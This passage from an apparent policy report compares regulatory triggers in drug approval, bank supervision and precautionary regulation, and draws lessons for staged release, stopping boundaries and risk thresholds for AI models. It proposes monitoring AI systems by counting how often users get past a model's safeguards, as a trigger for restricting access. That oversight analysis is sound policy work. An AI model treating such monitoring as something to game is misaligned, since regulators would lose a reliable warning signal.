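Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. Their sample cannot support this because it consists of complaints, mostly from a handful of critics. Four in 88 is the share of complaints that they upheld, not the share of precautionary measures that were mistaken. To estimate the second share, researchers would have to take every precautionary measure from a given period, including the ones nobody complained about, and find out how many of the dangers were real. They would need an equally systematic sample of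 misses for the comparison.

The definition also keeps the count low because it excludes cases where a regulator spends heavily on a real but trivial danger. It is also hard to show that something is harmless. The international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 unresolved cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the sample.

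The chapter draws on an earlier article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), which Cox criticised in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). Cox argued that the article's criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The study still shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since at least 28 of the 88 dangers listed were real by the study's criteria and regulators had never acted on another 11.

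### What carries over to untested AI capabilities

An AI statute can borrow the practice of requiring less evidence to order a test than to impose a ban. It can also let regulators reason from similar cases, as the EPA did when it suspected an acid because related chemicals had harmed animals. If one model gives novices substantial help with a virus, regulators have a reason to test a similarly trained model. This inference is weaker than in chemistry because a little more training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

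The numerical limits are much harder to apply to AI, because there are no dose-response data for it showing how often harm occurs at each level of exposure. Toxicologists can give animals high doses, or study heavily exposed workers, to estimate the effect of the lower doses that most people receive. Regulators can then say that a given concentration of a chemical adds one in 10,000 to the risk of cancer. OSHA made estimates of this kind before reissuing its stricter benzene limit in 1987.

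Nobody knows what would count as the dose for an AI model. It could be the number of users, the number of dangerous answers or the skill of the person asking. Doubling the number of users might not change the risk of an epidemic if none of the new users wants to cause one, while a single capable attacker could be enough to cause one. Researchers also cannot start a small epidemic to see how the risk changes with the amount of help a model gives.

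Even good data from a substitute can mislead. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. A model's test scores may be just as poor a predictor of what a novice can achieve in a laboratory with the model's help.

The cancer range also applies to individuals whose risks are largely independent. If a million people each face an added risk of one in 10,000, about 100 of them will develop cancer as a result, spread over many years. A one in 10,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people has the same expected number of victims, but if the attack happened, all million would die in one event. A limit that is tolerable for a contaminated site could therefore be far too lax for an AI model.

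Environmental regulators have sometimes acted without precise dose-response data. EPA concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that endangers health, and the D.C. Circuit still upheld its rule. Congress had considered requiring "specific findings" before EPA could act on such dangers, but dropped the requirement. The court instead demanded "adequate reasons and explanations" for judgements at the limits of scientific knowledge. An AI statute could likewise require the regulator to publish its reasons for believing each step from the model to the harm. If the statute required a numerical finding of risk, the regulator might never be able to act on a capability that nobody had tested.

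## Triggers in drug regulation

American law lets a company sell a new chemical only after a finding that it is not likely to be dangerous, and the rules for drugs are stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug on the market without approval, which in practice comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency must refuse if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Because the company carries the burden of proof, the FDA can keep a drug off the market without estimating the probability of harm.

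### The clinical hold

Companies can meet this standard only by testing the drug on people, so the law treats trials differently. Before a trial, the company sends the FDA its plan, along with the laboratory and animal results. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these, unless the agency objects. If the FDA does nothing, the company can run a small trial but still cannot sell the drug.

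The FDA objects to a drug trial by ordering a clinical hold, which delays the trial or suspends it if it has started. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the FDA may order a hold in Phase 1, the earliest stage of human testing, if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. According to FDA's *Use Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct*, "credible evidence" that an investigator has submitted false information can also justify a hold.

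Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on who takes it. The statute requires officials to consider the design of the trial, the disease and the health of the participants. A risk that is unreasonable for a healthy volunteer may be acceptable for someone with a fatal illness.

An FDA division director can impose a hold quickly, by telephone, and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. The FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays on hold until it does.

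Terminating the company's permission to test the drug is harder. The FDA must normally propose termination and give the company 30 days to respond. It can terminate at once only if continuing would present "an immediate and substantial danger", and a more senior official, the director of one of its centres, must make that decision.

### How the TGN1412 trial changed first doses

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system. All six had life-threatening reactions, while two others given a placebo did not, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. The Royal Statistical Society (2007) records that the volunteers were in intensive care within hours. The British medicines regulator suspended the trial.

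The dose had looked very cautious by the usual method, which applies a safety margin to the highest dose that has no observable effect, or no observable harmful effect, in animals. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* notes that monkeys had received 500 times the volunteers' dose. But if a drug affects people much more strongly than animals, even a dose far below the harmless animal dose can be dangerous.

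An expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended starting instead from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. It also recommended giving the first dose to one person and watching for a reaction before treating others, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Because the reactions to TGN1412 began within hours, a day's wait would probably have limited the harm to one volunteer. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* now lists failure to stagger doses in this way as an example of a reason for a hold, if the product has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions.

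The lower dose makes an unexpected harm less severe, and staggered dosing exposes fewer people to it. Neither change depends on a better estimate of the probability of harm.

### Stopping a trial early

Later trials can run for years, so a committee usually checks the results along the way. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If a drug does nothing and the committee checks five times, stopping the trial if the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, it will find a false effect about 14% of the time.

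Committees therefore use a stricter threshold for early results. One common rule, the Haybittle-Peto boundary, is to stop a trial early only if the groups differ by at least three standard errors. A standard error measures how much the difference typically varies by chance.

Suppose 16 patients have died in a trial with two equal groups. If the drug has no effect on deaths, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √16, or 4 deaths. The committee would stop for benefit only if at least 12 more patients (three standard errors) had died on the placebo than on the drug, which means a split of at least 14 to 2. Chance would produce a result at least that favourable to the drug about once in 480 trials.

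For harm, the committee might reasonably use a boundary of two standard errors and stop if 12 patients had died on the drug and 4 on the placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a result at least that bad would still occur in about one in 26 trials. That risk is easier to accept than the same risk of wrongly stopping for benefit, which may lead regulators to approve a useless drug for everyone. After a trial is wrongly stopped for harm, the company can often run another, and in the meantime participants don't have to keep taking a drug that appears harmful.

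However, under the weaker boundary, a run of bad luck could end the trial of an effective drug, especially if the committee checks often. The company might not pay for another trial. For a fatal disease with no treatment, the risk of losing the drug could justify waiting for stronger evidence of harm.

### Approval and emergency suspension

To approve a drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute defines this as well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. One such investigation can be enough if there is confirmatory evidence. The statute sets no numerical limit on side effects, but it requires a structured assessment of benefits and risks.

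The burden of proof stays with the company after approval. The FDA can withdraw a drug if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer "shown to be safe". But it must first offer the company a hearing, which takes time. If there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the health secretary may suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this power.

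A hazard can be "imminent" before anyone has been hurt, as under the waste statute. eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* allows the FDA to find such a hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm. An AI statute could copy that wording.

A secretary first used the power in 1977, against a diabetes pill called phenformin. The pill could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. In October 1976 the FDA's advisers had unanimously recommended removing it, and a consumer group petitioned for its suspension the following April. In July the secretary ordered an end to general sales within 90 days. Seven doctors and six patients sued. Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* in the case, *Forsham v. Califano*, sets out the evidence.

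The FDA estimated that phenformin caused between 0.125 and 2 deaths a year per 1,000 users. One patient's risk was therefore at most 1 in 500 a year, which is far from likely. But the FDA also estimated 4 to 60 deaths a month in total, which implies about 370,000 users, so some deaths were almost certain. Whether phenformin would have met a "likely" trigger depends on whether the law refers to harm to a given patient or to anyone at all.

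The secretary considered five things:

1. how severe the harm could be while ordinary withdrawal proceedings ran their course;
2. how likely it was in that time;
3. the risk to current patients of losing the drug;
4. how likely the proceedings were to end in withdrawal anyway;
5. whether there were other ways to protect the public.

Most of these factors correspond to parts of the break-even calculation. The first two are the loss and its probability over the period of the order, the third is harm the measure would cause, and the fifth is whether a less burdensome measure would be enough. The fourth, which has no counterpart in the formula, makes the secretary less likely to suspend a drug that the FDA will later allow back.

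The judge rejected the plaintiffs' argument that a hazard is imminent only in a crisis and, borrowing from pesticide cases, held that a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the ordinary proceedings was enough. The proceedings could have taken another 6 to 12 months, and the secretary expected 10 to 700 deaths in that time. It did not matter that experts disagreed, that much of the data was old or that other drugs might be just as dangerous. However, the court was deciding only whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily, not whether the estimates were right.

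Even this emergency measure was slow. The 90 days ended on 23 October, after the date set for the ordinary hearings to begin. At the estimated rate, 12 to 180 people would have died during those 90 days if patients had kept taking the drug as before. The judge still found the delay reasonable, because patients needed time to switch to other treatments. The secretary also arranged a limited supply of the drug for the few patients for whom its benefits outweighed its risks.

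### How often to approve a drug that does not work

By convention, a trial has a 2.5% chance of succeeding if the drug is ineffective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this false-positive rate should be to minimise expected harm to patients. They found 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

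An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), explains the method. A regulator can make two mistakes: approving an ineffective drug that has side effects, or rejecting an effective one. Let R be the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the cost of a wrong approval. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the trial should count as a success when the result exceeds

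z* = d/2 − ln(R)/d

standard errors. Here d is the average result for an effective drug, also in standard errors. When the two mistakes are equally costly, R is 1 and the cut-off lies halfway between no effect and the expected effect.

The estimate of R uses a score from 0 to 1 for each disease, based on the deaths and disability it caused per patient in the United States in 2010. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Dividing these by 0.07, the score for the side effects of medical treatment, gives an R of about 10 for pancreatic cancer and 0.7 for prostate cancer. With d at about 2.8, the cut-off for a pancreatic cancer drug is roughly 0.6 standard errors, compared with the conventional 1.96.

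The model also chooses the size of the trial. A larger trial is more accurate but delays an effective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each additional patient per group costs 0.004% of the loss from rejecting an effective drug altogether. At 1,027 patients per group, the delay for pancreatic cancer thus costs about 4% of that loss. These are some of their results for 25 diseases:

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients per group |
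|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The false-positive rate is the share of ineffective drugs that pass. It doesn't measure how many of the drugs that pass are ineffective. If half of the candidates work, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed under the looser standard would be ineffective, compared with about 3% under the conventional standard in a trial that detects 90% of effective drugs.

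The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best false-positive rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the optimal trial is then smaller. The model also assumes that every ineffective drug has the same side effects and that the FDA can't later discover its mistake and withdraw the drug. The percentages are therefore too unstable to write into law. The finding that regulators should accept weaker evidence for more severe diseases is more reliable, because it follows from the difference in harm between approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one.

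An anonymous FDA official told Pharmalot, a pharmaceutical news site, that the analysis was "overly simplistic". The official pointed out that the agency already has an accelerated approval programme for life-threatening diseases, which does not lower the standard of evidence. But a faster decision doesn't help patients if the standard is too strict for their disease.

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier information. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, report that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when a trial draws on substantial prior information. Companies may instead propose a criterion based on risks and benefits. Because companies could choose optimistic assumptions, Gelman and colleagues want them to state their assumptions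 clearly and let reviewers see how much these affect the result. They also consider it crucial to agree on the criterion in advance.

### Delay and wrong approval

Phenformin shows why even a careful approval process will let some dangerous drugs through. At the estimated death rates, if 1,000 people had taken phenformin for a year in a trial, the chance that none of them would die from lactic acidosis was between 14% and 88%. A much larger trial would have been more likely to reveal the danger, but patients would have waited longer for the drug. No affordable trial can detect every rare harm, so regulators also need the power to suspend a drug after approval.

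Delay can also be a mistake. In February 2026 the head of the FDA centre that oversees vaccines refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The FDA reversed the decision a week later. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the agency could make up for such a missing comparison by combining the trial data with the extensive evidence on other flu vaccines, instead of requiring a new trial.

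A week's delay is minor, but a new trial would have taken much longer. People harmed by delay are also harder to identify than those harmed by a drug. Doctors could count the patients who developed lactic acidosis on phenformin, but nobody can name the patients who would have avoided flu had a vaccine been available sooner. A regulator that hears mainly from identifiable victims will tend to be too strict, so it should estimate the harm from delay before each decision.

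### Staged release for AI models

An AI law could copy drug regulation's different defaults for trials and sales. A developer might notify the regulator and then release the model to a few hundred vetted users if the regulator did not object within 30 days. General release would require approval. In the virus example, the first users might be virologists whose identity the developer has checked. The regulator could order a hold solely because it had too little information to assess the risk.

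The developer and the regulator could also agree on stopping boundaries in advance, such as a number of successful attempts to bypass a safeguard. As in a drug trial, stopping for harm could require less evidence than moving to the next stage. To apply the lesson of TGN1412, they would base the size of the first stage on how few users could cause harm if the tests had missed something, not on how many users the tests appear to justify.

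The formula for drug trials shows that a default against untested models can hold back many safe ones. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and wrongly releasing it is 100 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. If safe and dangerous models differ by three standard errors on a test, the best pass mark lets through only about 1 in 800 dangerous models but holds back half of the safe ones. If they differ by six standard errors, the best pass mark holds back only about 1% of the safe ones. The default is therefore much easier to defend if regulators also invest in better tests.

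### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may help one person debug software and another grow a virus, and no single comparison of benefits and risks covers both. A regulator could approve particular uses or groups of users, but only the company running the model could enforce those limits, and nobody could enforce them on a downloaded copy.

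AI models also change more easily than drugs. A drug application must state the drug's full composition, and the company cannot amend the application to cover a different drug. Developers update their AI models often, and users can retrain models they have downloaded. An AI law would have to specify how large a change requires a new approval. If the threshold were too low, developers would spend much of their time waiting for approval, and if it were too high, the model in use might have little in common with the one approved.

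Staging is less protective when the harm falls on outsiders. A drug trial mostly endangers its participants, who have consented, so treating ten people instead of a thousand limits the possible harm. Releasing an AI model to a few users first limits fraud and bad medical advice, but one of the first ten users could still use it to start an epidemic.

Finally, drug regulators can stop the supply. A company whose permission to test a drug ends must recall or otherwise dispose of its unused stock, and phenformin patients would eventually have run out of pills. Copies of a model's weights do not run out, so a regulator that approves their publication cannot stop the supply later by suspending approval. It has to require all the evidence it needs before approval, because it cannot act on evidence that arrives afterward.

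## Triggers in bank supervision

Drug regulators make their main decision before a product goes on sale, whereas bank supervisors mostly deal with firms that are already operating and must decide when a weakness is serious enough for them to force a change. A bank can weaken for years and then fail within two days, so supervisors who wait for clear proof may get it too late.

### Capital for all but the worst year in a thousand

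A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it is unable to repay depositors. The Basel Committee writes international standards for bank supervision. Its *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains a formula for the capital a bank needs against losses on its loans. The committee set the formula's confidence level at 99.9%, which means losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average.

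The bank estimates how many borrowers default in an average year (PD) and what share of a defaulted loan it loses. It should cover average losses from its income and provisions, and hold capital for the rest. To find the default rate in a very bad year, the formula uses

N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)],

where N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and R measures how strongly the borrowers' fortunes depend on the general economy.

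Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to large companies for one year, and 1% of such borrowers default in an average year. The committee's rule for R gives about 0.19, and the formula then gives a default rate of 14% in the very bad year. If the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, it loses about $560 million. Average losses are $40 million, so the bank needs about $520 million of capital to cover the rest.

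The thousand-year figure holds only if the inputs are right. If they are wrong, the same $560 million runs out much sooner:

| Error in the bank's inputs | How often losses exceed $560 million |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000 years |
| R is really 0.30 | Once in about 210 years |
| The average default rate is really 2% | Once in about 150 years |
| Both | Once in about 56 years |

The committee expected errors of this kind and chose a confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for them. That level is therefore a target with a safety margin, not a forecast that banks will fail once in a thousand years. An AI regulator that copied the figure without a margin for error would be less cautious than the committee.

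The formula also assumes that a bank has many small loans and that one factor, which the committee interprets as the state of the global economy, causes all their shared losses. The capital for a loan depends only on that loan, not on what else the bank holds. This makes the formula simple enough for many countries to use, but it overlooks concentration, as when a bank lends mainly to one industry, so supervisors have to deal with that separately.

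The single factor affects the whole banking system too. If a thousand banks held similar loans, the formula would imply an average of one failure a year, but there would be no failures in almost every year and then most of the banks would fail together. A limit on the risk from each AI model would have the same weakness if many models shared a flaw.

### Prompt Corrective Action

In 1991, the US Congress created Prompt Corrective Action, a system that sets out what regulators must do when a bank falls short of its capital requirements. Regulators place banks in categories according to their capital ratios, which compare capital with assets. Once a bank's measured ratio is low enough, the law requires regulators to respond, with increasingly severe measures as the bank falls into lower categories.

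The system had its hardest test after 2007, when more than 300 banks failed and cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the audit office of Congress, found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were comparable to those at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

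These comparisons cover only banks that failed, so they leave out any that the process rescued. Regulators told GAO that the process encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But the process had not achieved one of its main goals, preventing large losses to the fund.

The main weakness of capital as a trigger is that it falls late. If a bank lends heavily to property developers and they stop selling houses, the bank is in trouble at once, but its capital drops only when it records the losses. By then the regulator may be unable to save it. GAO found that other indicators, including the quality of a bank's assets and its access to cash, were important predictors of failure. They were also better than capital at identifying the banks that failed without ever triggering the process.

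Regulators had put more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases they still took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or its capital fell low enough to trigger the process.

Of 29 specialists whom GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system. Their most popular options were to adjust the capital categories for each bank's riskiness, raise the ratios, or add a trigger based on something other than capital. Regulators raised the ratios in 2013 but did not add another trigger. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asked Congress to require one, and Congress had not acted by February 2026.

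### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the insured limit, so customers had a reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The bank invested the deposits mainly in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The Government Accountability Office reported an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $20 billion.

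A trigger based on capital gave no useful warning. When supervisors last rated the bank's capital, in August 2022, they gave it the highest grade. Rules that applied before 2019 would have required the bank to count unrealised losses on some of its securities, lowering its reported capital by $1.9 billion in December 2022.

The supervisors had plenty of other evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review counts 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The table combines this review with the chapter on individual risks, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

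| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank managed its access to cash poorly | Issued six findings; put off the annual rating to gather support for a downgrade |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit had fundamental weaknesses | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| From July 2022 | It repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it had enough cash | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
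| August 2022 | Its governance was deficient | Made the first downgrade since 2017 |
| November 2022 | Its interest rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | Customers were withdrawing their deposits | Had not yet delivered an informal enforcement agreement after more than seven months' work |

The cash shortfall is the most telling entry. It broke a regulation, and the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate correction. They had a measured signal and a rule, but they could still describe the breach as less serious.

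Several things slowed the supervisors down. They had rated the bank satisfactory in July 2021, when they still assessed it by the standards for smaller banks, and some staff questioned whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. Supervisors also usually sought agreement from colleagues in Washington before changing a rating. Staff described pressure to meet a higher standard of proof and to reduce the burden on banks, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors dropped a planned enforcement agreement about the bank's computer systems because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it.

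The review could not determine how much each of these mattered, and who deserves the blame is still a political question. In September 2026, a new independent review reported initial findings that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main vulnerabilities (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). But *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes these findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they add little independent evidence. The earlier and later accounts agree that supervisors acted too slowly, but differ over how well supervisors understood the danger.

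### The new American rule on "likely" harm

In August 2026 two other American bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued a rule on when they may take enforcement action against an "unsafe or unsound practice". The practice must be imprudent. It must also either have already caused material financial harm or, if continued, be "likely" to cause such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to the Federal Register (2026). Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

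The OCC and FDIC considered several of the options that face an AI legislator. Their *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) mentions 10% and 51% as possible minimum probabilities of harm. The agencies rejected any numerical minimum because they thought it impossible to quantify future events precisely, and for the same reason did not require harm to be more likely than not. They also rejected standards based on "reasonably foreseeable" harm and harm "under stress conditions that are plausible". Critics had objected that a regulator who waits until harm is likely will often be too late, and that the rule would exclude improbable disasters.

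The word "likely" is less strict where it refers to the insurance fund, because regulators can act if a practice is likely to create a material *risk* of loss, even if the loss itself is improbable. For example, a bank with poor arrangements for emergency borrowing may be in no immediate trouble but more prone to fail in a crisis. Similarly, OSHA had to show only that a significant risk from benzene was likely.

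The rule sets a lower threshold for a formal warning, called a matter requiring attention, which requires only that harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The OCC and FDIC argue that supervisors could have used this standard to deal with SVB's problems early, because they could have foreseen a large rise in interest rates throughout 2022.

That is a weak defence of the rule, since SVB had already received many warnings but no supervisor forced it to correct the problems. Under the new rule a bank must respond to a warning, but failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. A supervisor still has to show that harm is likely or has already happened to issue an enforcement order on that ground. Making warnings easier to issue achieves little if a company can ignore them without consequences.

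### "Failing or likely to fail"

European Union law uses a similar word for a much more drastic measure. Authorities may take over a bank and restructure it or wind it up if it is "failing or likely to fail" and certain other conditions are met. They can act before the bank runs out of money, but they must make a judgement about its future rather than rely on a single ratio.

Requiring a high probability of failure makes sense for a measure that takes a business away from its owners. But a run can turn an unlikely bank failure into a near-certain one overnight. By the evening of 9 March 2023, SVB was obviously likely to fail. A week earlier, supervisors would have struggled to show this, although they knew about most of the weaknesses that caused the run. The requirement can therefore work for closing a bank, but it is met too late for supervisors to correct the bank's weaknesses. An AI regulator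 would have the same problem if it could act only once a model was likely to cause a disaster.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the supervisor or the bank chooses a "severe but plausible" scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether the bank would survive it. This does not require estimating how likely the bank is to fail. Like Britain's reasonable worst case, the scenario is used for preparation and is not a prediction.

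Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and $50 billion of bonds, which lose 5% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If a stress test assumes a rise of two points, the bonds lose $5 billion. The bank still has $3 billion of capital and passes.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. Each percentage-point rise in interest rates costs this bank $2.5 billion, so a rise of 3.2 points would use up all its capital. The supervisor then asks whether such a rise is plausible, and what else would have to go wrong. The bank might survive by holding the bonds until they are repaid, unless depositors withdrew their money and forced it to sell. So the supervisor also asks how quickly depositors could leave, a question that someone looking only at interest rates might miss.

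Reverse stress tests are useful when nobody knows which scenario to choose, because they show which assumptions the bank's survival depends on. Someone still has to judge whether the route to failure is plausible, and the tests can miss routes that nobody thinks of.

The SVB case shows why it matters who chooses the assumptions. When the bank failed its own cash tests, managers arranged more funding, though too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions. In April 2022 they dealt with a breach of an interest rate limit by changing their model's assumptions about deposits, which left the actual risk in place. The bank became subject to stress tests run by the supervisor when its assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but because of a transition period, the first test would not have taken place until 2024.

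### Automatic and discretionary triggers

With an automatic trigger, companies know in advance what will happen and officials have little room to delay. But the trigger depends on one measurement, which may lag behind the danger, as capital does, or be open to manipulation, as SVB's models were. Companies can also adjust their behaviour to stay just below a threshold. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might have limited its size to avoid the stricter rules that applied before 2019.

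Discretion lets supervisors use everything they know, including evidence that no formula covers. At SVB they used it mainly to gather more evidence. Each delay probably looked reasonable at the time, because another examination was always due and a premature downgrade would have been embarrassing. The staff interviews suggest that discretion also lets the burden of proof rise without a change in the law.

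Official reviews concentrate on banks that failed, so the evidence against discretion is incomplete. When a supervisor quietly persuades a bank to fix a problem, no inquiry follows. The reviews therefore cannot show how often discretion works, though they do show that it can fail even when the evidence of a problem is strong.

Combining automatic triggers with earlier signs of trouble may work better than using either alone. GAO recommends automatic triggers based on signs such as poor management or exposure to interest rates. A trigger based on rapid growth would have caught both large banks that failed in March 2023. SVB's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021 and Signature Bank's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. But two failures are too few to estimate how many sound banks such a trigger would also catch.

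Some false alarms would be acceptable. Suppose correcting a bank's weaknesses costs $200 million, a figure invented for illustration. Correcting 100 banks would then cost $20 billion, the same as the estimated loss from SVB, so a trigger that prevented one such failure would break even with 99 false alarms. A similar calculation would show how many false alarms a proposed trigger could produce and still be worth having.

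Another option is to let examiners use their judgement to identify a problem, but require stronger action by law if the bank has not fixed it by a deadline. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider stronger action when a problem remains at the end of an examination cycle. GAO points out that this instruction would have applied to Signature Bank as early as 2019 but would not have required anyone to act. The FDIC said it intended to make escalation the expected response. The Federal Reserve was still evaluating its own procedures in August 2026.

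### What carries over to AI

As in bank supervision, AI laws could require developers to act when a measurement crosses a threshold. In the virus example, a law might require the developer to count how often users get past the safeguard on virology questions. If the count exceeded a set number in a month, the developer would have to limit those answers to verified users until it had repaired the safeguard. The regulator should specify how to count, or the developer could end a breach by changing the definition, much as SVB did by changing its model.

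The choice of signal matters as much as the obligation to respond. Bank capital lags behind the danger to a bank, and deaths or large financial losses would likewise lag behind the danger from AI. Failed safeguards and overdue repairs would appear earlier. Many AI developers already use capability thresholds as signals, but they generally choose both the threshold and the response themselves.

Regulators could also set the scenarios. They might ask every developer what would happen if someone stole its model's weights, or if a safeguard failed unnoticed for a week. If every developer used the same assumptions, their answers would be easier to compare and harder to manipulate. The rules would have to apply quickly, because a transition period like SVB's could last longer than a model stays in use.

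The 99.9% standard cannot simply be applied to frontier AI, because it depends on long records of loan defaults and bank failures. The Basel Committee used years of data on defaults and losses to estimate R, and GAO could test its indicators against hundreds of failed banks. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so a claim that a model is safe in 99.9% of years would rest almost entirely on assumptions.

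Capital also has no close equivalent in AI. A bank's capital absorbs financial losses whatever their cause, so it gives some protection even against dangers no one foresaw. Money set aside by an AI developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic but would not stop it.

Finally, supervisors know how to close a bank. When SVB and Signature failed, state regulators shut them and named the FDIC as receiver to take charge of what was left. The FDIC's insurance fund, which banks pay for, covers losses to insured depositors. Officials can more easily act on a prediction of failure because they know what will happen to the customers. A law that let a regulator take over an AI developer would have to specify who would secure the model's weights, who would keep the service running for hospitals and other users that depend on it, and who would pay.

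## Estimating the danger of an AI capability that has not been tested

AI regulators have no equivalent of banks' records of past defaults, so a regulator that needs a probability has to estimate one by combining tests, models of how harm would occur, expert judgement and forecasts. The precision required depends on what the law's threshold measures.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues wrote the first full account of risk thresholds for frontier AI in 2024. They distinguish risk and capability thresholds from compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. It classes general-purpose models trained with more than that as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on their developers.

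| Threshold | Example | When a regulator can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 operations in training | Before training starts | Poor guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | Substantial help to a novice in making a pathogen | Once there is a model to test | Tests can miss the capability |
| Risk | Adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an attack | Once someone has estimated the risk | Estimates are still very unreliable |

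Koessler and colleagues would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and capabilities to decide when a developer must add safeguards. Risk thresholds would mainly help set the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose the law tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model's help leads to an outbreak. Analysts expect one untrained person a year to try to make the virus, and think one success in ten would cause an outbreak. That person's chance of success with the model's help must then be 1% or less. The regulator can set this limit as a capability threshold, and testers can check it without estimating the chance of an outbreak again. If the analysts expected ten attempts a year, the limit would be about 0.1%.

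Fixing the tolerable risk first makes it harder for a company to decide what is tolerable after seeing its results. It also lets the regulator change the required safeguards as knowledge improves, without reconsidering how much risk is acceptable. But the capability threshold is only as accurate as the guesses about attempts and outbreaks used to set it, and those guesses are easy to forget once the law contains a single figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

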